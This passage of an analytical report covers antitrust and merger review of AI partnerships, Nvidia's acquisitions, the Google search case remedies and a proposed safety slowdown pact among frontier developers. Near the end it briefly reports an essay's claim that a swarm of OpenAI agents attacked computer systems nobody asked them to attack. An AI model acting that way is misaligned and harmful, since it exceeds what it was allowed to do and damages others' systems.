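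### Why the UK could not review Microsoft and OpenAI

An investor can steer a company without owning most of it, so UK law recognises three levels of control. Material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy, de facto control is the ability to determine it, and legal control usually means owning a majority of the votes. The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor any of these levels of control, or moves it to a higher one, if the target's UK turnover is large enough or the two companies together supply more than 25% of some product or service.

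Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and over $13 billion in total. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft gained material influence with the first investment, a finding Microsoft accepts. The CMA did not investigate in 2019 because OpenAI then sold nothing in the UK. The deadline for reviewing a deal is normally four months after it closes and becomes public, so the deadline for the 2019 investment had long passed by the time OpenAI mattered commercially.

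The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had since moved up to de facto control. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later. Microsoft appeared to have helped bring him back, so the CMA began to investigate in December. It examined three sources of control:

- Microsoft was the largest investor, but it could not appoint a director. It gained a non-voting observer's seat on the board in December 2023 and gave it up the following July.
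- Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute. In January 2025 the companies relaxed this to a right of first refusal on most new capacity, which allowed OpenAI to build data centres with other partners.
- Microsoft held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, though OpenAI could also sell its own technology.

In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI's policy but did not control it. Microsoft's level of control, as the law defines it, had not changed since 2019, so there was no merger to review. *Open and shut?*, an analysis of the decision by the law firm Macfarlanes, highlights evidence that OpenAI acted against Microsoft's interests, for example by negotiating to put ChatGPT features into Apple's devices.

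The compute terms changed less than two months before the decision, and Macfarlanes suggests the companies may have altered the partnership in response to the inquiry. If so, the CMA obtained something like a remedy, but it had no power to enforce it. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reports that the CMA's head of mergers said the result was not a "clean bill of health", and that critics suspected political pressure. The government had replaced the CMA's chair with a former Amazon executive that January. But the legal reasoning follows from the 2019 finding, and a bolder authority would have faced the same deadline.

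Other AI partnerships fell outside UK merger review for different reasons. Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not meet the turnover or market-share tests. The CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, and that Microsoft had none over the French developer Mistral. The law firm Weil points out that the Mistral decision sets out how a supply contract could confer influence without a large shareholding. The table compares how the two systems generally treat the main terms of AI deals.

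| Term | US notification | UK test of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Voting shares count; non-voting shares are exempt | Relevant, even well below 25% |
| Cloud credits | Usually none, since they pay for a service | Relevant if the developer depends on them |
| Revenue share | Usually none, since it is a right to payment | Weak evidence alone |
| Exclusive compute contract | Usually none, since it is a supply contract | Potentially strong evidence |
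| Non-exclusive licence with hiring | Usually none | Can be a merger if the team and technology amount to a business |

### The terms of three partnerships

The most detailed account of such terms is the FTC's study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024 the agency sent orders to all five companies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions without suspecting them of an offence. The companies supplied documents until September 2024, and FTC staff published a redacted report in January 2025.

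| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported commitment to the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to the second $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investors received equity and a share of revenue, although Amazon's and Google's equity reportedly carried no votes. Some also gained consultation rights, advance notice of important decisions, or exclusivity. At least one contract stopped a developer from releasing a model through its own service before offering it on the partner's cloud, or from keeping a better version for its own customers. Such a clause gives a cloud company some control over a developer's products even without a seat on the developer's board.

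Developers received discounted compute, engineering help and access to the investors' customers. The investors could see information that suppliers do not normally get. One investor tracked its partner's weekly revenue, and another planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One investor called its partnership a "bridge" until its own models became competitive.

The FTC staff identified three areas of concern. First, a cloud company might withhold scarce chips from developers that compete with its partner, and the partnerships might concentrate engineering talent. Second, spending commitments, exclusivity and the work of adapting systems to another company's chips could make it costly for a developer to change supplier. Third, cloud companies could use confidential information to build competing products. To support the first concern, the report quotes a 2023 document in which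 a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups needing short bursts of computing. But chips were scarce everywhere that year, and the document does not show that the partnerships caused the shortage.

All five commissioners voted to release the report, but two objected to the chapter on these concerns. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, told readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism", arguing that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He also wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to big technology companies' dominance, and that the FTC must keep those companies from controlling the developers who could challenge them. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection and suggested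 a further inquiry into whether such contracts restrict speech. Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, said in the agency's announcement that the report showed how partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs.

Ferguson was right that the evidence was limited. The staff did not question competing developers or compare the partners' discounts with those other large customers negotiated, and they wrote that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond their scope. The study is good evidence of what the contracts contained in 2024, but it shows little about how they affected the market.

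### Suppliers that finance their customers

FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which an investor's money returns to it as payment for its own services. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer that must spend all of it on the investor's cloud, and serving the developer costs the investor $2.4 billion. The investor gets a $4 billion stake at a net cost of $2.4 billion, while a pension fund would pay the full $4 billion. This advantage disappears if the cloud has no spare capacity, because the investor could have sold the same capacity to someone else for $4 billion. The investor would then have to benefit in other ways, such as by locking in a customer or learning early what developers will need. One company in the study noted that it could resell the equipment if its partner failed.

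Chipmakers have since adopted the same practice on a larger scale. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. Wallstreetcn reported in July 2026, in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*, that Nvidia had guaranteed $250 billion for OpenAI.

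A small stake in a customer rarely gives a chipmaker control, so a merger authority may find nothing to review, even if the accompanying contract keeps other chipmakers out. Paying a customer to try a product can increase competition when the supplier is small. In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price as OpenAI installed AMD's chips. The same kind of payment from a supplier that already has 86% of the market may leave too few customers for its competitors.

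The Justice Department's wider investigation of Nvidia covers its investments and sales practices. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, citing Reuters, reports that officials are asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, Groq's technology, which Nvidia obtained without merger review, is helping it extend its dominance. The investigation began under President Biden, and no court has found that Nvidia broke the law.

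### Predicting harm and deciding the case

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, is a conventional takeover, so the dispute is about its effects. Nvidia announced the deal on September 3, 2026 for $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain staff, and expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. The site hosts over 3 million models and serves more than 18 million developers, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). By October 29, the department had announced neither a second request nor a challenge.

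Reviewers usually look for three kinds of harm. In a horizontal merger, two competitors become one, and reviewers use the HHI as a first indication of the damage. In a vertical merger, a company gains an input or a sales channel that its competitors need and may restrict their access to it. A dominant firm may also buy a small company before it grows into a competitor. Nvidia and Hugging Face operate at different layers, so the main risk is vertical. Nvidia might make its own chips the default on Hugging Face's site, display models tuned for other chips less prominently, or use download data to learn what its competitors' customers are building.

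A reviewer then asks whether the merged company could do this, whether it would profit, and whether competition would suffer. On the question of profit, suppose that favouring its own chips would cost Nvidia $100 million a year in lost business on the site. If Nvidia sold $200 billion of chips a year and kept 60% of each extra sale as profit, favouritism that raised chip sales by 0.1% would earn it $120 million. Nvidia would therefore have a strong incentive even if the effect on chip sales were tiny. Its ability to favour its chips is less certain, because anyone can copy an open model to another site, although moving the site's 18 million developers would be much harder.

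The authority can clear the deal, accept conditions or go to court to block it. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds. A binding version of that promise would need to cover search rankings, default settings and access to competitors' data, with an outside auditor checking compliance for years. Blocking the deal would require less supervision. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors also used, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later. On the public evidence, strict conditions seem enough for Hugging Face unless Nvidia's internal documents show a plan to favour its own chips. One risk of conditions is that companies can lobby over a settlement, as the dispute over the HPE-Juniper merger showed.

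Some mergers concentrate power without much effect on any market. In February 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, in a deal that reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion. The two barely competed and Musk already ran both, so merger law gave little basis for challenging one person's control of a launch business, a satellite network and a frontier AI developer.

### Reforms and the case for leaving partnerships alone

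Requiring notification based on deal value would help most where the test now depends on turnover. Germany requires notification of some deals worth over €400 million, and Austria of some worth over €200 million, even if the target has few sales. But Germany also requires the target to do substantial business in the country, which is why the Inflection deal escaped review there. In the United States the test already depends on value, and the Groq deal was worth more than a hundred times the threshold. The American gap is in what counts as an acquisition. Congress could close it by requiring notification when a company pays more than the threshold for a licence and, within a year, hires the licensor's founder or a quarter of its technical staff. The exact fraction is a judgement, and companies would try to stay just below it.

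Powers to call in deals below the thresholds are more flexible but less predictable. In 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, the EU's top court ruled that the European Commission could not take cases from national authorities that lacked the power to review them. Several countries now have their own call-in powers, and Italy used its power to send Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai to the Commission, which cleared it in December 2024. For partnerships, it would be more useful to set a new review deadline each time the parties substantially amend the terms. This would have allowed the CMA to look again at Microsoft and OpenAI in 2021 and 2023, though investors would never be entirely sure that a deal was safe.

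The strongest reform is a presumption against purchases by dominant firms, which would require the buyer to prove that a deal does no harm. A 2021 bill in Congress would have done this for the largest online platforms, but it did not pass. A presumption suits markets where targets are young and their future importance is hard to prove. It would not cover the Groq or Poolside deals unless the law treated them as acquisitions.

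Defenders of partnerships reply that these deals finance companies that might challenge the incumbents. The FTC staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of money and computing for the two developers they studied, and both are now among the leading model developers. Poolside shows what can happen without such a partner. Its founders told shareholders that they had six weeks in late 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of chips, failed and lost the cluster, according to 권 (2026), in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수*. The chance of a lucrative sale also attracts investors to start-ups, and Groq's investors would probably have earned less if Nvidia had been unable to bid.

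This argument is persuasive about money but much less so about the conditions attached to it. Microsoft gave up much of its exclusivity in January 2025 and the partnership continued, so exclusivity was not essential by then, whatever its role in 2019. The argument fits hiring-and-licensing deals worst. Nvidia has made offers to more than a hundred of Poolside's staff. Poolside plans to pass Nvidia's $6 billion licence fee to its existing investors by the end of 2027, 信報 reports, so only the separate $1 billion investment clearly finances the company.

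Authorities could therefore leave most minority stakes alone and focus on exclusivity, limits on where a developer may sell its models, and investors' access to confidential data. They should review large hiring-and-licensing deals as acquisitions. A presumption of harm is easiest to justify when a dominant firm buys a direct competitor or a platform its competitors depend on. That presumption would apply to Nvidia's deals with Groq and Hugging Face, but not to an investment in a developer that remains free to buy chips elsewhere.

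## Bringing cases against dominant firms and choosing remedies

Merger review does not cover a firm that becomes dominant without buying other companies. Authorities can still use competition law against such a firm, but they have to prove that it protects its position by excluding rivals. The US government's case against Google over internet search is the most useful recent example for AI, because the judge extended a remedy for search to chatbots that did not exist when the government sued.

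### What an enforcer must prove

Under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the enforcer must define a market and show that the firm has monopoly power in it, usually by pointing to a large and lasting market share protected by barriers to entry. It must then show that the firm won or kept the monopoly by excluding rivals. A firm that grew through what the Supreme Court in 1966 called "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident" has not broken the law. Since an appeals court ruled against Microsoft in 2001, judges have examined the conduct in steps. The enforcer shows harm to competition, the firm offers a legitimate business reason, and the enforcer must then rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighs it.

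A firm breaches Article 102 of the EU treaty if it is dominant and abuses that dominance. The EU courts presume dominance at a 50% market share. The European Commission does not have to show that the abuse created the dominance. It also decides the case itself, subject to appeal.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) sets out how the government met the American test. Google's share of US searches rose from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, while Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6%. Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers over $26 billion a year under long contracts that made it their exclusive default search engine. These contracts closed about half the market to rivals. Without those searches, rivals lacked the user data they needed to match Google's quality, so they won few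 users.

Google argues on appeal that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The Justice Department replies that even a firm with the best product may not use contracts to keep rivals from competing. They could both be right, because Google may have deserved to win each contract, but holding nearly all of them for years may have kept rivals from becoming good enough to win one. The same could happen with contracts for the default AI assistant on a phone.

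### Conduct that matters most in AI

Exclusive supply, the offence in the Google case, is the easiest offence to picture in AI. A cloud company might require a developer to buy all its compute from that company, or a chipmaker might give its best prices to customers that buy no other chips. One such contract with a small developer excludes almost nobody, so the authority has to add up all the firm's contracts and estimate how much of the market they close to rivals.

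Tying means selling one product only to buyers who take another. Google licensed its Play app store to phone makers on condition that they preinstalled its search engine, and the Justice Department has asked about a possible tie involving Nvidia's networking equipment. But when a company builds a chatbot into its office software, it can argue that the chatbot is a feature of a single product. American courts have been reluctant to condemn this kind of integration without detailed proof of harm.

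A firm is self-preferencing when it favours its own products on its own platform. In 2024 the EU's top court upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for giving its shopping service better placement than rival services. The United States has no comparable general rule against self-preferencing, and the judge in the search case found no legal or factual basis for banning it.

The two systems also differ on when a dominant firm may refuse access. US law rarely obliges a firm to deal with its rivals. EU law traditionally did so only when the rival could not do without the input, but in a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's top court relaxed this test for platforms built for others to use. That could matter for AI developers that sell access to their models. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the coding start-up Windsurf's direct access to its models, amid reports that OpenAI would buy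 Windsurf. Anthropic was not dominant and could choose its customers, but a dominant developer that did the same in Europe might have to justify the decision.

Switching costs help to prove market power but are not in themselves an offence, though a dominant firm may break the law by raising them deliberately. In AI, they arise from software written for one maker's chips, an assistant's stored memory of its user, and the fees cloud companies charge customers to move their data out. From January 12, 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud providers from charging customers to switch, whether or not the provider is dominant.

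### The Google search case

| Date | Event | Years since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| October 20, 2020 | The Justice Department and 11 states sue Google | 0 |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 2.1 |
| September 2023 | The trial begins | 2.9 |
| August 5, 2024 | Judge Amit Mehta rules that Google broke the law | 3.8 |
| September 2, 2025 | Mehta decides on remedies | 4.9 |
| December 5, 2025 | Mehta enters the final judgment | 5.1 |
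| February 3, 2026 | The ban on exclusive contracts takes effect | 5.3 |
| Late 2026 or early 2027 | Earliest date on which rivals could receive data | At least 6.1 |

No witness at the first trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that searches in the company's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years. Google objected that chatbots were outside the markets in which it had broken the law. Judge Mehta used a test from the Microsoft litigation, under which a remedy may cover a new technology if it can do a similar job to the products the monopolist shut out and has a reasonable chance of weakening the monopoly.

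Google therefore may not sign exclusive contracts for its Gemini app, just as it may not for its search engine. It may not require phone makers to install Gemini as a condition of licensing the Play Store, or forbid partners to carry a rival chatbot. It must also share part of its search index and data on how users interact with results with competitors, and sell them search results. Mehta rewrote the definition of a competitor so that companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could apply for this access. Applicants must plan to compete "in or with" the search markets, meet security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security, so who benefits from a competition remedy can depend on a security judgement.

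The order lasts six years. It does not require Google to report its investments or to give publishers more control over how it uses their content, because Mehta saw no connection between either proposal and the violation he had to remedy.

### Why the judge refused to order a sale of Chrome

Google's browser, Chrome, uses Google search by default and accounts for 20% of US searches. The government wanted Google to sell it. Mehta gave several reasons for refusing:

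- Google broke the law through its contracts with other companies. It built Chrome itself, and the government had not alleged that the Chrome default was illegal.
- A sale requires stronger proof that illegal conduct caused the monopoly. Google's quality and steady innovation had also contributed, and after two trials Mehta could not attribute enough of its dominance to the contracts.
- The government had not shown that milder remedies would fail.
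- Chrome depends on Google's infrastructure for sign-in, security and data storage, so a buyer might get a much worse browser. Over 80% of its users live outside the United States, the only country in the case.

The government also asked for a ban on Google's payments for default placement, which was probably the more important request. Its economist estimated that a sale of Chrome would move 7% of the market to rivals and that a payment ban could move 31%. Mehta thought the 31% figure too speculative. A study by Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing access to Google's data would shift only about 1%. On these estimates, Mehta refused the remedy with the largest effect, the payment ban, and chose the one with the smallest, data sharing. However, the study covered desktop computers, and smaller search engines might gain more than Bing.

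Mehta refused to ban Google's payments for default placement because a ban might harm others. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it could go out of business, and phones might become more expensive. Google might even profit at first, since many partners would keep it as the default without being paid, saving it tens of billions of dollars. Mehta said he would reconsider if competition did not recover. His caution about Mozilla is understandable, but he also acknowledged that Google could continue to outbid everyone, which is how competition stalled in the first place.

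### Where the case stands

Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and the states appealed in February. The department no longer seeks a sale of Chrome. It argues that Mehta made a legal error by weighing harm to Google's partners before deciding whether any remedy without a payment ban would restore competition. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) argues instead that the order goes too far, because it forces Google to deal with rivals and covers AI markets that no court has examined. Both parties asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but the court had set no date when the department filed its brief on October 21. A decision before 2027 is unlikely.

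The order is only partly in effect. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that in May Mehta refused to pause the data sharing during the appeal because the sharing was still months away. Google can ask again once it is close. Google also told the court that enforcers were demanding measures beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

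### Litigation and the pace of AI

A case filed in December 2026 that moved at the same speed would reach final judgment in January 2032. If a developer's compute tripled every year until then, it would have grown about 270-fold.

A market can also change so much during a long case that the original market definition no longer fits. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025 because the judge found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube and no longer had a monopoly. The FTC has appealed. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* concludes more generally that innovation in such markets continues while courts decide cases.

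The search case only partly supports that lesson, because technical progress had created possible challengers to Google but had not yet given them a way to reach Google's users. Microsoft put AI into Bing and believed it had closed the quality gap on desktop computers, yet no new distributor made Bing its default. Neeva, a start-up that built its search engine on AI, shut down because it could not get distribution.

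The case affected Google's conduct before it ended. Weeks before the remedies trial, Google waived contract terms that had limited three Android partners' freedom to install other companies' AI assistants. A pending case can protect a young market this way, provided the firm expects to lose and the enforcer has made clear which contracts it objects to. But the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge warned in *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies* that if Mehta paused the remedies for a long appeal, Google might lock up AI distribution as it had search distribution.

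### Rules that apply before anyone proves harm

The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids much of this delay by imposing duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates by size and importance. Google must share anonymised search data with rival search engines because it is a gatekeeper, and the Commission does not have to prove that Google excluded anyone. The Commission opened proceedings on January 27, 2026 to settle the details and adopted a decision on July 16, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. AI chatbots that offer search can also receive the data.

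That took under six months, but the duty had applied since March 2024. In the meantime, Google offered data from which its privacy method had removed almost every rare search, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*. Rivals most lack data on rare searches, and Mehta expected data sharing to help most there. The Commission required Google to share more detailed data, protected by contracts and audits, at a price based on Google's costs. A second July decision gives rival assistants the kind of access to Android that Gemini already has. Google says the decisions endanger users' privacy and security, as Search Engine Journal reports. Rare searches can identify people, so the objection has some force, but it does not justify giving rivals data they cannot use.

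The Act fits cloud computing less well because its thresholds count users, and a cloud's customers are mostly businesses that serve users of their own. In November 2025 the Commission opened inquiries into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds anyway, aiming to finish in about 12 months. If designated, each company would have six months to comply. In a third inquiry, which it planned to complete in about 18 months, the Commission is examining whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing. That question matters more for AI than designation does, because the duties were written for app stores and social networks and do little to govern how scarce chips are allocated.

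The UK's regime is more tailored. The CMA can give a firm "strategic market status" in a digital activity where the firm has substantial and entrenched market power, and then write rules for that firm. It designated Google in search in October 2025, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms later that month. The search designation covers the AI answers on Google's results page but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of those AI answers. Mehta had rejected a similar idea because it was unrelated to Google's violation, but the CMA can impose rules without finding a violation.

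Authorities can also speed up an ordinary dominance case by ordering interim measures, which require early evidence of an offence and a risk of serious harm before the final decision. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would bar general-purpose AI chatbots from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, while keeping its own Meta AI in the app. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms that December, before they took effect for existing chatbots. The European Commission opened its own case the same month, covering the rest of the European Economic Area, and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose interim measures. In March Meta offered to admit rival chatbots in Europe for 12 months, for a fee. The dispute could shift to the fee, because a high enough one would exclude rivals as effectively as a ban. Still, Italy acted within about ten weeks of the announcement,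 and for AI an early order may be more useful than a perfect one five years later.

### Choosing a remedy

Courts often class access and interoperability as behavioural remedies, but they require different kinds of supervision and fail in different ways.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who supervises it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, such as search data for chatbots | Rivals get an input that the firm controls | A regulator or expert committee, for years | The data are old or incomplete, the price is high, or approval is slow |
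| Interoperability, such as rival assistants on Android | Rivals' products work with the firm's | A regulator with its own engineers | The firm changes the interface or keeps the best functions for itself |
| Behavioural, such as a ban on exclusive contracts | The firm must stop or start specified conduct | The enforcer, helped by rivals' complaints | The firm gets the same result by other means, such as outbidding rivals |
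| Structural, such as the sale of a business | The owner, and so the incentive to favour one's own products | A trustee until the sale, then almost nobody | The business works badly alone, or no suitable buyer exists |

Supervision can start slowly, as it did with Google's technical committee, the expert body that helps enforce Mehta's order. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), Mehta appointed the committee's first three members on January 21, 2026, but they spent ten weeks negotiating contracts before they could begin. In early April the committee asked Google for information about security standards and an interview with an expert, but Google had provided neither by May 4. Once officials choose privacy safeguards for user data, Google has six months to install them. A later report by the U.S.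 Department of Justice (2026) shows that in August the parties were still discussing who would protect the committee's staff against legal claims.

Google pays for the committee, so time is a bigger problem than cost. An enforcer could save months by drafting the experts' contracts, the security rules and the application form for rivals while the judge is still considering the remedy.

Both kinds of remedy have drawn reasonable criticism. ITIF, a think tank that opposes breaking up technology companies, questions in *Breakdown, Not Breakup* (2025) whether the shared data come from illegal conduct or from scale that Google earned fairly. Mehta narrowed the data for this reason, but nobody can separate the two precisely. From the other side, Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that judges have twice found that Google broke the law and left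 it with its competitive weapons. In the second case, over advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused in September 2026 to order a sale and instead imposed rules on Google's conduct. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases.

These rulings suggest that an American court is unlikely to separate a technology company from an AI laboratory it built itself. Courts order sales more readily when the firm bought the asset illegally, so a cloud company's stake in a developer is a more realistic target. An enforcer that wants a sale as a fallback must also prove its case for one at the outset. Mehta rejected a conditional sale of Android partly because the government offered no evidence that it would work. But courts can revisit a remedy that fails. In 1968 the Supreme Court told a lower court to consider stronger measures against the United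 Shoe Machinery Corporation because ten years of milder ones had not restored competition.

For AI, a ban on exclusive contracts is the best first step, because it needs little engineering and can start at once. Access and interoperability requirements should follow where rivals lack a specific input. A forced sale is worth its risks mainly where a firm controls an input so scarce that no supervisor could detect favouritism in time.

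### Whether political power should count as a harm

All these remedies aim to restore competition. People have long disagreed about whether competition law should also try to reduce a firm's political power, and AI has made that dispute more urgent.

Defenders of the consumer-welfare standard, which the legal scholar Robert Bork popularised in the 1970s, judge conduct by how it affects price, quality, choice and innovation for buyers. Economists can try to measure these effects, and a judge can reject a case that lacks evidence of them. The standard also protects efficient firms from rivals who complain only because they are losing. Defenders can accept that companies corrupt politics and still argue that election and lobbying law should deal with corruption directly, since a break-up may raise prices and still leave several rich companies with the same political interests.

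Neo-Brandeisians, named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, reply that Congress feared private power as well as high prices when it wrote the antitrust laws, and that a firm can sell cheap, excellent products while becoming too powerful for a democracy to govern. Frontier AI fits this worry well because prices for a given level of capability have fallen steeply. A test based on prices might therefore reveal no problem until a few firms had become indispensable to the state.

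The political scientist Erik Peinert warns of a second danger, that an authoritarian government can easily control concentrated companies. A large company has contracts, licences and court cases in many parts of government, and each gives officials a way to threaten the whole business. He suggests that the *Washington Post* softened its criticism of President Trump because its owner, Jeff Bezos, feared for his companies' cloud and space contracts. Peinert proposes an "explicitly political antitrust" that would ban conglomerate ownership regardless of its effect on competition, most strictly in media, search and social networks. Such a rule could have applied to SpaceX's purchase of xAI.

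Peinert says that German industrialists met Hitler and funded his party a few weeks after the Enabling Act made him a dictator. But the meeting was in February 1933 and the Act passed in March, so the industrialists were funding an election campaign before Hitler had those powers. The example is therefore better evidence that concentrated wealth can help to end a democracy than that a dictator can easily command such wealth.

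Recent American evidence on whether dispersed ownership protects against government pressure is mixed. The legal industry is fragmented, yet nine large law firms made agreements with the Trump administration in 2025 after it threatened or punished firms it disliked. Four others sued and won public victories in the lower courts. Fragmentation didn't prevent the pressure, but it left some firms willing to resist.

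The strongest objection to a political standard is that officials would have to decide whose power is excessive. Even under laws with an economic test, President Nixon discussed on tape in 1971 using the threat of antitrust suits to influence the television networks' coverage. If "too much political power" were itself an offence, an administration could sue an AI developer that criticised it, spare one that donated to its allies, and defend both choices as law enforcement. A judge could not check the claim of excessive power against market shares or prices.

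A fixed rule is less open to political abuse than a broad standard. Congress could forbid every company above a stated size to own both a frontier developer and a major news or social network. Politicians could still write the threshold with an enemy in mind, but they would have to do so in public, before the case arose, and their friends would have to obey the same limit. The rule would also make some harmless combinations illegal.

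## Deciding whether rival developers may agree to slow down

Competition law treats rivalry as a protection for the public. Several people who run frontier developers now say their rivalry has become dangerous, because each company improves its models faster than it can make them safe. An agreement to slow down might reduce the danger, but it would resemble a cartel's agreement to restrict output and could entrench the developers that lead today.

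### Why a safety pact resembles a cartel

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers as willing to slow down together but afraid to do so alone. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a developer that slows down alone loses $20 billion of business to its rival and cuts its own expected losses from a catastrophe by only $5 billion. It will keep racing. If both slow down, each loses $6 billion from delayed sales but cuts its expected losses by $10 billion. Both would gain from a binding agreement, but neither will slow down without one. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause for six months, but none did (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

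However, a joint slowdown could be profitable even if the danger were imaginary. If OpenAI and its rivals all agreed to cut their compute spending by a fifth, OpenAI would save $10 billion of the $50 billion it planned for 2026 without falling behind, and customers would wait longer for better models. So an outsider can't tell a safety pact from a cartel by checking whether the members profit.

Companies have made agreements of this kind before. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement to slow AI would be morally different, because developers would be holding back a technology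 they consider dangerous rather than one that protects the public. But like the carmakers' agreements, it would be a promise between rivals to develop something more slowly than they could.

### From Amodei's essay to Kaplan's reply

In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Axios reported that, by the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had petitioned the US government to support an international system for slowing AI.

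On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a fuller proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic adopted the first step at once. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, for the second step, Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them.

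OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also trains frontier models, wrote that "Dario is right". *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind also agreed, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already dissented. Altman differed from Amodei in saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

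FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on September 15. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers to protect them from challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026).

The Buist lawsuit followed on September 18. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Since the Supreme Court's *Twombly* decision in 2007, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, because rivals may lawfully do the same thing independently. This standard favours the defendants because, although their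 leaders had publicly endorsed a slower pace, they had announced no joint terms, and letting in evaluators does not reduce anyone's output.

But public statements carry some risk. In 2006 the FTC settled a case accusing Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a conference call with analysts to invite its only competitor to end a price war. Amodei asked the government for permission, which makes his essay harder to treat as that kind of invitation.

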